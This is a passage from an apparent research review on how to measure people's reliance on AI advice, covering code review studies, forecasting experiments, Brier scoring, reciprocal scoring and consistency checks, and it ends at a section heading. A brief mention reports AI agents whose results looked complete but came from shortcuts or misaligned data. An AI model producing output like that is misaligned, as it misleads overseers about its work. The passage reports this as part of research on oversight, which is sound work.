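People rarely accept or reject a long report or a large code change as a whole, so researchers have to choose what counts as one decision. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that someone may agree with a model's argument and still not follow its recommendation, which leaves it unclear whether they relied on the model.

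Suppose an AI writes a market report with 40 factual claims and a recommendation. An analyst deletes four claims, corrects six, keeps the other 30 and sends the report to a client with the recommendation unchanged. The analyst's acceptance rate is 75% if we count claims and 100% if we count reports. If the recommendation depends on a single claim, how the analyst handled that claim matters more than either figure.

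| Unit | What counts as acceptance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The claim reaches the final text with its meaning intact | Gives trivial and decisive claims equal weight, and misses anything the AI left out |
| Code change | The edit is still there when the person submits the work | Misses faults that arise from how several edits interact |
| Whole deliverable | The person sends it, merges it or acts on it | Gives one data point for hours of work, and hides what the person fixed first |

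Software can compare the AI's draft with the final version. Normalised edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final version and divides the total by the length of the text. It is easy to compute but ignores meaning. Deleting the word "not" from a 1,000-word report changes 0.1% of the words and may reverse the conclusion, while reformatting a table can produce a large distance without changing the content.

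The moment when researchers record acceptance also matters. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced programmers in a trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up AI code. People often begin their review by clicking "accept", so a study should also record how much of the accepted material they keep.

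People often correct agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, by giving them another instruction. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten biologists analyse their own tissue images with Claude Science, an agent that writes and runs analysis code. Eight of them asked the agent to redo a step with different settings or methods, 29 times in all. The agent may then have produced every line of the final output even though the person rejected several earlier versions. Researchers need to save each version and instruction, or they will mistake this supervision for passive acceptance.

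Some supervision happens before the AI produces any output. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at one company. The developers listed actions the agent must never take, argued with it over its plan and split the work into smaller pieces that were easier to test. A developer who spends an hour on the plan and then accepts the code unchanged may be more careful than one who edits the code heavily.

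Long tasks also make the first judgement hard to collect, since few people will write a whole program unaided just to provide a baseline. Researchers can instead ask them to note the approach they would take, then estimate the probability that the agent's work is correct before and after reviewing it.

A study should always record what people decide to do with the whole deliverable, because that decision is usually the one with consequences. This gives few data points when tasks are long. In Becker and colleagues' trial, about 490 hours of work produced only 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. Scoring each claim or code change gives many more data points, but decisions about claims in the same report are not independent, so the analysis has to group them by report and by person. Whether a submitted change was good enough is a separate question, which METR, the research group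 that ran the trial, has asked project maintainers in other work.

### Which checks people make

Hugie and colleagues counted what the biologists consulted when they assessed the agent's work. The biologists consulted images 101 times, the agent's written explanations 50 times, plots and tables 33 times, code 31 times, and the automated comments of a second AI built into the product 18 times. The researchers also graded how closely people looked, recording 104 glances, 75 close inspections and 22 cases of someone returning to the same result.

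Four of the ten biologists opened napari, a separate image viewer, where they could zoom in and compare a result with the original tissue. One of them took 24 minutes after the first failed attempt to get a working view. Researchers who relied only on the AI product's own log could miss these checks, which were among the most thorough in the study.

Scientists who program reported mostly informal checks. O'Brien and colleagues analysed 506 written accounts from mid-2025, in which researchers described one task and how they had judged the result. Most worked at US universities and most used chatbots. They ran the code in 53% of accounts, inspected its output in 23% and read the code in 19%. Only 2.8% mentioned a test suite and 2.0% a review by another person. Code that runs without an error message can still use the wrong statistical test. O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people mentioned,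 and treated a phrase such as "I tested it" as running the code, so these percentages may understate how often people checked more thoroughly.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked. They reviewed the result afterwards and used four shortcuts: they assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof of correct code, skimmed summaries and file lists, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, although different models can make the same mistake. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the participants mostly delegated small tasks, so the findings may not apply to how people supervise agents that run for many hours.

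A final result can look right even when the agent reached it improperly. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) followed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks and then examines their outputs and activity logs. Closer review showed that some results that seemed complete came from a shortcut or from misaligned data. A study should therefore record whether a person looked only at the result or also at the steps behind it.

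Screen recordings capture most of this, but they take a lot of work to analyse. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds, separating activities such as writing code, prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They dropped faulty recordings, cases of cheating and tasks whose recorded and reported times differed by more than 20%, which left 84 hours.

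### Asking people what they did

A questionnaire costs much less than recording behaviour. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time, but the survey did not record whether they actually did. Confidence ratings can't replace such a record either, because O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between how confident scientists were in their evaluation of the AI's output and which checks they reported.

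The trial by Becker and colleagues shows how wrong self-reports can be. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

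The developers in the trial misjudged how their work compared with what would have happened without AI. Their forecasts of how long each task would take were reasonably good, correlating at about 0.6 with the actual times, which were also self-reported. Someone asked how much a model influenced their decision also has to compare it with what they would have done without the model. People can probably report what they have just done more accurately, so a short form after each task asking which files they opened is safer than a question at the end about how carefully they checked.

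The 19% slowdown comes from a trial of early-2025 AI tools and is a poor guide to current ones. METR (2026) ran a larger follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the real benefit is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers left out some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take a person twenty. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

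A reliance study that requires people to work without AI may lose the heaviest AI users, so it should record who declines to take part and which tasks people withhold.

METR (2026) has since surveyed 349 technical workers, asking how much more value they produced with AI. This can differ from how much faster they worked if AI also changes which tasks they choose. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that the answers implied gains of 1.4 to 2 times, with METR's own research staff giving the lowest estimates. Those staff may have been more cautious because they knew about the earlier result, but the survey cannot show whose estimates were accurate.

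### Counting checks

It is also tempting to treat careful checking as a sign of appropriate reliance. But checking costs time, and it is worth the cost only when:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose an agent's script has a 10% chance of containing a fault, and a 20-minute review has a 50% chance of catching it. The review then prevents a fault one time in twenty. If the script is for a demonstration and a fault would waste an hour, the review saves three minutes on average, so it is not worth doing. If the script handles payments and a fault would take 100 hours to fix, the review saves five hours on average.

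Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, and another who was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Scoring them by minutes of review would make the second developer look careless.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that little checking combined with heavy reliance may be a sign of over-reliance, but the same pattern appears when someone has learned from experience that a system is dependable. Passi and Singh warn that reliable agents also make people complacent, so a decline in checking over several weeks could reflect either complacency or learned trust. To tell which, researchers need the AI's error rate, which they can't measure without correct answers. They can still vary the stakes while keeping the AI the same. If people check its output for a payment system no more than its output for a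 demonstration, they are probably not weighing the consequences of an error.

Thorough checking can also fail, even though it would score highly on effort. A biologist in Hugie and colleagues' study opened the agent's results in napari, saw some unusually large cells and attributed them to the type of tissue, but they looked large because the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for finding cell boundaries. A developer in the interviews reviewed every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and thought the lines "looked legit".

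### Simulated users

Some researchers use language models in place of human participants, which would make reliance studies fast and cheap. Wang and Hu (2026) tested this substitution in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* by repeating a human experiment called Rel-A.I. In the original, 50 people saw a question and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's", then chose whether to use the hidden answer or look one up themselves. The experiment measured how often people relied on the AI across five subject areas and three levels of expressed certainty.

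Wang and Hu gave the same 90 questions to several open models. In their main test of four models, Mistral Small came closest to the human reliance rates, differing from them by 22.5 percentage points on average. The expected difference between two groups of 50 people is about 2.5 points. When an AI sounded certain about college mathematics, people relied on it 90% of the time, while Mistral Small did so 43% of the time.

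A simulation could get the overall level of reliance wrong and still predict which conditions raise or lower it, which is often what a researcher wants to know. Mistral Small relied more on confidently worded output, as people do, but the effect was much too small. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points. A second human sample was off by about 3.5, and an estimate of no difference between subjects would have been off by only 4.6.

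Giving the models varied personas did not solve the problem. For one smaller model, Phi-3.5 mini, personas cut the error in overall reliance from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised the error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

Wang and Hu compared simulated users with only one small human study. Its individual responses are not public, and they had to guess which wording went with which question. They tested no model with more than 72 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial systems, which may do better. Until someone shows that they do, simulated users are suitable for finding faults in a study's software and instructions before people take part, but not for estimating how much people will rely on an AI.

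## Waiting for the answer to become known

If a question is about the future, researchers can record people's judgements now and score them once the answer is known. This design, called delayed resolution, suits forecasts best. It also works for research findings that another team is about to test and, with more difficulty, for code that stays in use.

### From question to score

A study of this kind has five steps:

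1. Choose questions with deadlines inside the study period.
2. Write down what will count as each answer and which source will decide it.
3. Ask each participant for a probability, show them the AI's forecast, and ask again.
4. Wait for the deadlines to pass.
5. Look up the answers, then score the first forecasts, the final forecasts and the AI's own.

Writing good questions takes a lot of work, because a vague one may have no clear answer even after the event. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to draft 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. After the deadlines had passed, an expert looked up the answers to a random 100 by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each. Three had no valid answer, one of them because a US government shutdown had halted data collection. AI agents that looked up the same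 answers made four mistakes. They had particular trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened, such as an addition to a sanctions list. These mistakes put wrong answers in the answer key, so a person should check at least a sample.

Each forecast also needs a time stamp, because an improvement caused by fresh news can be mistaken for the effect of good advice. Bosse and colleagues tested whether an AI forecasts better after breaking a question into smaller ones. The extra research took place two days after the original, so newer information may explain some of the improvement.

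The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The analyst who put the chance of an interest-rate cut at 40% moved to 65% after seeing an AI forecast of 75%. If the bank cuts rates, this change improves the analyst's score from 0.36 to 0.12. If it does not, the change worsens the score from 0.16 to 0.42. Neither result shows whether moving was wise, so a study needs many questions.

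The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has probability q but reports p can expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest, and so best, when p = q. Without the squaring, a person who believed 60% would do best to report 100%. The logarithmic score is also proper and penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists both scores.

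### How much weight the advice deserved

Suppose a forecaster moves the same fraction of the way towards the AI's forecast on every question. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can calculate which fraction would have given the best Brier score. With f for the first forecast and a for the AI's:

deserved weight = Σ (a − f)(o − f) ÷ Σ (a − f)²

Replacing o with the person's final forecast gives the weight they actually gave the advice. This weight is an average of the weight of advice on each question, with larger disagreements counting more, so questions where the two forecasts nearly match no longer distort it.

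The same formula can be rewritten in terms of the two Brier scores:

deserved weight = ½ + (Brier score of first forecasts − Brier score of AI) ÷ (2 × average squared gap between them)

For example, suppose people's first forecasts score 0.20, the AI's score 0.17, and the average squared gap between them is 0.05, a typical disagreement of about 22 percentage points. The best weight for the AI's advice is then 0.5 + 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 0.8. If people gave it a weight of 0.4 on every question, their final forecasts would score 0.176. The advice helped them, since 0.176 is much better than 0.20, but they under-relied on it. They would have scored 0.170 by copying the AI and 0.168 by giving its advice a weight of 0.8.

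In practice, people follow some advice more closely than other advice. If their final score is better than the 0.176 that a constant weight would give, they followed the AI more closely where its advice was more worth following. If the score is worse, they did the opposite. This comparison separates too little reliance from badly chosen reliance, as Guo and colleagues' two losses do for yes/no decisions.

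If people can consult several sources, a regression can estimate how much weight they give each one. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, did this in a forecasting game with 69 participants. When advice came from both a company's AI and a personal AI assistant, participants gave about a third of the weight to their own first judgement. When reaching the personal assistant took an extra step, some people did not try and others tried but failed. Studies should therefore record whether each person saw the advice, so that people who never saw it are not counted as having rejected it.

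Public forecasting records rarely show who consulted an AI. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for indirect evidence of AI influence in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what language models predicted, but they also moved towards the eventual outcomes. After allowing for that, Spiro found no statistically significant shift towards the models' predictions. The analysis had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so the result is weak evidence that forecasters ignored AI.

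### Why better accuracy does not prove appropriate reliance

In an early experiment, a language model set up to give poor advice improved people's forecasts. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six numbers that would be known around the end of December. One was how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that month. Some participants could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The control group had a weaker model instructed not to forecast.

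The answers were quantities, so the researchers measured absolute error instead of the Brier score and rescaled it to make the questions comparable. Participants with the good assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and those with the flawed assistant had one 28% lower. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. But when the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the flawed one was further from the truth on all six questions. It overestimated Mediterranean arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant.

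One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the computing power behind the currency), had a large effect on this result. Many people gave numbers that were far too low, perhaps because they confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. The flawed assistant's users gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer. Without this question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. The researchers decided to try excluding the question only after seeing the data, so the ranking of the two assistants is uncertain.

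Even without the Bitcoin question, people did better with the flawed assistant than with the control model. Bad advice can improve accuracy if people's own guesses are worse, or if discussing a question makes them think harder. Suppose someone's guess is 100 too high, the AI's is 60 too high, and the person copies the AI's. Their error falls by 40%, even if they could have spotted the AI's mistake by checking. If a better AI's guess is only 10 too high and the person moves halfway towards it, their error falls by 45%, although they should have moved further. The gains are similar, even though the first person accepted the advice carelessly and the second was too cautious.

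Schoenegger and colleagues compared groups of people, not each person's forecasts before and after the advice, so their results cannot separate these explanations. The control group also had a weaker model, so the experiment did not compare AI help with no AI.

A newer trial suggests that people can also fail to use good advice. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) analysed 77 people who worked in teams of three on live questions from Polymarket, a betting market. People without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, while four language models working alone averaged 0.055. The 42 people who could use one of those models averaged about 0.136, so they missed most of the models' advantage.

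Ming then grouped these 42 people by how they had used the AI. The 24 who mostly adopted its answers scored 0.104. Nine used it to check a guess they had already made and scored 0.317, worse than answering 50% every time. Another nine worked through the question with it in several rounds and scored 0.038, better than any of the models alone. But the groups are small, Ming formed them afterwards, and the most successful group also scored higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility. The trial therefore cannot show that teaching people to use AI that way would make them as accurate.

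### The changing cost of ignoring AI

A level of reliance that was sensible one year can be too low the next because the AI has improved. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten leading AI systems, or bots, on the same questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots cannot copy them. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question, on a scale where zero means the teams did equally well. In spring 2026, they trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points the following season.

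The 2025 gap was statistically significant, but neither 2026 gap was. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this comparison uses an old set of human forecasts and leaves out the discussion and updating that make teams of superforecasters accurate. The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result.

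These comparisons help show how much weight a professional should give a bot's forecast, but they do not measure reliance, because the professionals never saw the bots' forecasts. By the formula above, an AI that is as accurate as the person should get a weight of one half, because averaging two different forecasts cancels some of their errors. If the two typically differ by 15 percentage points, averaging them improves the Brier score by about 0.006 over either alone, and a professional who ignores the AI misses that improvement.

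Ordinary forecasters lose far more than the professional does. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025 language models forecast better than the median member of the public. In Ming's trial, the gap between people without AI and the average model was 0.092, about 15 times the professional's loss.

### How many questions a study needs

Outcomes are so noisy that a study needs hundreds of questions to measure a modest gain. Suppose advice improves the Brier score by 0.02 on average, and the improvement varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs:

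(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2² ÷ 0.02² = 784 questions

More participants per question cannot replace more questions, because they reduce only the error caused by differences between people. A thousand people may all follow the AI's 75% forecast of a rate cut, but the bank still makes only one decision. Suppose the improvement on a single question also varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.3. The study then needs about 960 questions with 10 people per question, or about 800 with 100 people. It needs at least 784 questions however many people answer each one.

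No participant has to answer every question. For the version with 960 questions, 240 people could answer 40 each. Researchers should also start with more questions than they need, because some may turn out to have no valid answer. Bosse and colleagues estimate that this was true of about 4% of their questions, compared with about 8% on a leading platform where people write the questions.

Most existing studies are much smaller. Schoenegger and colleagues' 991 participants answered six questions, and Ming used 30. Ming reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.144 to 0.150 for people without AI. That narrow interval describes how those people did on those questions, but it is little evidence of how they would do on others. Even 500 questions may not be enough to detect a small effect. Bosse and colleagues tested breaking questions into smaller ones, and the Brier score improved from 0.141 to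 0.132. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, the new method did better 94.4% of the time, just short of the usual standard.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the consequences of one election may all depend on who wins. Of Bosse and colleagues' 1,499 questions, 121 concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza. If 784 questions come in groups of eight, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as 253 independent questions. Researchers should limit how many questions depend on one event and treat each group as a unit in the analysis.

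*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that linked questions also reward gambling. An AI that assumes one candidate will win an evenly balanced election, and bases all its other forecasts on that guess, has a 50% chance of scoring very well. If the guess is right, researchers running a study that year would conclude that people should have followed the AI more. Human participants are similarly tempted to gamble when only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize. Schoenegger and colleagues reduced this temptation by drawing three winners at random from the ten most accurate forecasters.

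AI models share blind spots in forecasting too, so asking several models adds little independent evidence. Spiro compared three models on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of this correlation is built into the measure, because the models' errors on each question depend on the same outcome. For example, two forecasters who always answered 50% would have an error correlation of 1.

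### Leaks, short deadlines and outdated models

Researchers can avoid the wait by backtesting, which means asking an AI to forecast past events as if they had not happened yet. However, the answers may leak to the AI. Xu and colleagues distinguish leaks through the information supplied with a question from leaks through the model's training data. Either kind makes the AI look more accurate than it would be on a real forecast. Researchers then overestimate the deserved weight of its advice, so people who sensibly discounted the advice appear to have under-relied on it.

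Restricting the AI to old web pages does not reliably keep out later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some pages had also changed since their listed dates. A model's training data can include information from after its official cutoff, so Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of several months after the cutoff or using only events after the model's release.

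Spiro flagged 27.1% of questions as probable leaks because all three models were right and extremely confident. Without those questions, GPT-4o's Brier score worsened from 0.183 to 0.242, barely better than always answering 50%. The second score probably understates GPT-4o's ability, because the filter removes only questions that the models got right, including easy ones they may have forecast without leaked answers. Live questions avoid leaks because their answers are not yet known.

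An AI may also copy human forecasts it finds online, such as betting market odds. Its advice can still be useful, but a study would then be measuring reliance on those forecasts rather than on the AI's own judgement.

A safer way to shorten the wait is to use results that exist but are unpublished. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, asked people to predict whether 30 published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The results of the repeat studies were not yet public. People traded alongside algorithms in a market where the price served as the forecast. These mixed markets generally matched or beat markets of algorithms alone, with exceptions in marketing and education. A market price does not show how much each person relied on the algorithms, but a reliance study could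 use the same unpublished results and record individual forecasts before and after advice.

Needing answers within a few months also favours some questions over others. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved to "no". A person or AI could score well on these by learning that institutions are slow, but that would be a poor guide to whether the plan succeeds within ten years. Results from short-term questions may therefore not apply to long-term ones, and some long-term questions need a different method because they will not resolve in time to be useful.

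Researchers should also avoid long-term questions that happen to resolve early. A question about whether something will happen before 2036 can usually be settled this year only if the answer is "yes". Including only the long-term questions that have already resolved therefore makes "yes" artificially common. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of scoring.

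Even a three-month wait can leave researchers with results about an outdated model. Bosse and colleagues saved the research behind each forecast, so they could give the same material to Gemini 3 Pro when it came out near the end of their study. A reliance study can use this method to update its estimate of how much weight people should give the AI's advice, provided the new model has had no access to the outcomes. The method cannot update the estimate of how much weight people actually gave the advice, because they might respond differently to the new model's forecasts.

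### Code, and outcomes that nobody sees

For code, the later evidence comes from bug reports and from reverts, in which developers undo a change. A reviewer could estimate the probability that a change will need a serious fix within 90 days, see an AI's assessment, and then estimate it again. After 90 days, researchers would score the reviewer's two estimates and the AI's assessment against the project's records.

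These records are less reliable than an interest rate announcement. A team may revert sound code because its plans have changed, or fail to notice a fault in a feature that few people use. If 10% of accepted changes contain a serious fault and only half of those faults are found within 90 days, researchers who rely on the records will count the remaining faulty changes as good code. Researchers should read the reason for each revert and have specialists examine a random sample of changes with no reported problems.

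Rejected changes are harder to evaluate, because code that never enters the product cannot fail there. This is the selective labels problem, in which researchers see outcomes only for the cases that people acted on. This problem usually doesn't arise with forecasts. For example, a central bank announces its decision whatever the analyst predicted.

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 code changes. A reviewer accepts 850, of which 30 later fail, and rejects 150. The 3.5% failure rate among accepted changes is low, but it isn't enough to judge how well the reviewer tells good code from bad, because the number of faulty changes among the 150 rejected is unknown. If all 150 were faulty, the reviewer accepted 30 of 180 faulty changes, an over-reliance rate of 17%. If all 150 were sound, the reviewer accepted every faulty change, a rate of 100%. The under-reliance rate, the share of sound changes that the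 reviewer rejected, could be anywhere from 0% to about 15%.

To narrow this range, researchers need to find out what would have happened to some of the rejected changes. They can have specialists review a random sample or run it in a separate copy of the software. If 23 of 50 sampled changes prove faulty, about 69 of the 150 rejected changes probably were, which puts over-reliance at about 30%. Some faults appear only when real customers use the software, so even a careful check will miss some, and the true number of faulty changes may be higher.

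## Scoring people on questions that will not resolve in time

Some forecasts will not resolve during a study, and others never will. Perhaps nobody alive today will learn how many people pandemics kill over the next century, and if a country closes its schools during a pandemic, nobody will ever know how many people would have died if they had stayed open. Without an outcome, researchers can still compare different people's answers or check whether one person's answers contradict each other.

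### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe a procedure with three steps:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with good track records and divide them into two groups that cannot communicate.
2. Everyone forecasts the same questions, knowing that their pay depends on how close they come to the other group's median.
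3. The organisers calculate the medians and pay people more the smaller the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median.

To study reliance, researchers would show people AI advice between their first and final forecasts. They could then replace the outcome in the formula for deserved weight with the other group's median.

If a forecaster expects the other group to be skilled and honest, their own best estimate of the truth is also their best guess of that group's median. Research that improves the estimate then raises their expected pay. But this depends on what people expect of each other. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three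 say zero, or all three say 100 million, nobody gains by switching. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, 500 million is the only answer that can win. The prize must also be worth the effort, and people must expect careful research to lead others to the same answer.

The incentive fails in other ways too. Friends in different groups can agree on their answers in advance. A forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic scores best by matching its optimism, and one who has read an important article that the others will miss scores best by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. In a reliance study, a person who alone notices a mistake in the AI's advice faces the same problem,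 because correcting it could cost them money.

### How accurate reciprocal scoring was

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions that would resolve, so they could check its accuracy. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the temperature in New York and new COVID-19 cases in India. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, and another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A control group could win the same prizes at random.

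The main measure was the squared error of each person's central forecast, in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower scores were better. The median was −0.53 with ordinary scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. The difference between the two scoring methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). A secondary measure also covered people's high and low estimates for each quantity, and there ordinary scoring did better than reciprocal scoring (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

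Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this method differed slightly from the one Karger and colleagues had proposed, because participants were predicting a panel of experts rather than a group of equals. They may have assumed that the panel would be close to the truth, which would have given them a stronger reason to be honest. The result is therefore better evidence for scoring people against a panel they respect than for having two ordinary groups predict each other.

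The second study did use two equal groups, each of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters. In summer 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The two groups ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But they could read the same news and the same epidemiological models, so they could make the same mistakes. The question about total deaths did resolve, and the forecasters' combined median was 280,000, while the actual number was just under 379,000. Seven of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, although the differences were small on average.

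Rewarding people for predicting each other's answers does not guarantee that they will agree. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes a tournament on existential risk that rewarded its 170 participants for such predictions on some questions. One question was how likely a genetically engineered pathogen was to kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Even after long discussions, the median answer was 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among subject specialists. If an AI said 10%, following it would look wise only if the answer were judged against the specialists' median rather than the superforecasters'.

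### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction is a broader family of methods that score people by how well their answers predict other people's. One version works for yes/no questions and subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

score = agreement on the same question − agreement between answers to different questions

Suppose two people answer the same 100 questions about whether various proposed technologies will be in commercial use by 2050. Each answers "no" to 80 and "yes" to 20. They both say "no" to 72 and "yes" to 12, so they agree on 84%. If we compare one person's answer to a random question with the other's answer to a different one, they match about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Their score is the difference, 84 − 68 = 16 points. If both had said "no" every time without thinking, their answers would have matched 100% of the time on the same question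 and on different questions, so their score would have been zero.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for eliciting honest answers that nobody can check, and found only sparse, weak evidence that they work. In a 2014 experiment, people who played a simple peer-prediction game many times learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. People paid a fixed fee were more truthful. The game was unusually easy to manipulate, and telling the truth took no effort, so the fixed fee had an advantage it would lack in difficult forecasting.

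*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) also proposes peer prediction, in this case for scalable oversight. It scores an AI model by how much its answer helps a weaker model predict what other models will answer. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost through deliberately harmful training, even when the weaker model was about 60 times smaller. The proof that honest answers score highest assumes that each model reports or distorts an answer of its own, so it does not cover models that copy a common source.

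### Catching contradictions

Researchers can prove that some answers are wrong without comparing them with anyone else's. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses sets of related questions whose answers must obey a known rule. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

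The method can expose mistakes in systems that outperform every human. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, on 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board cannot change who should win. In 0.6% of them, doing so changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

The same idea works for long-term forecasts. Suppose an AI gives these probabilities for a new vaccine:

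- A large trial succeeds by 2035: 50%
- Regulators approve the vaccine by 2040 if the trial succeeds: 80%
- Regulators approve it by 2040 if the trial does not succeed: 10%
- Regulators approve it by 2040: 70%

The first three forecasts imply that the chance of approval is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%, which contradicts the fourth forecast of 70%. At least one of the four must be wrong, but the check does not show which. Lowering the fourth to 45% would remove the contradiction, but so would raising the trial's chance of success to 86%.

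To apply this to people, researchers could show everyone the 70% forecast and show a random half of them the other three forecasts as well. People who notice the contradiction should give the 70% less weight. If both halves give it the same weight, the people who saw all four either missed the contradiction or ignored it. Anyone who adopts all four numbers must have accepted at least one wrong forecast, so researchers can prove over-reliance without an answer key. They should also include sets of forecasts that don't contradict each other, to check whether people become suspicious just from seeing more numbers.

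*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures how serious a contradiction is by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, the total is ten points away from 100%, as it is if the model gives them 89% and 1%. But the guaranteed profit is nearly six times larger in the second case because errors near 0% and 100% matter more.

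Paleka and colleagues found that models whose forecasts contradicted each other less also tended to forecast more accurately. The correlation was above 0.9 for some consistency checks, but other checks were poor indicators of accuracy. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not improve.

Consistent answers can all be wrong. If the AI had given the trial a 90% chance of success and the vaccine a 73% chance of approval, its four forecasts would have been consistent even if the vaccine had no realistic chance of working. A person who corrects a contradiction may also change the wrong number. Consistency checks can therefore identify some over-reliance, but accepting consistent advice may still be inappropriate.

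### When everyone consults the same AI

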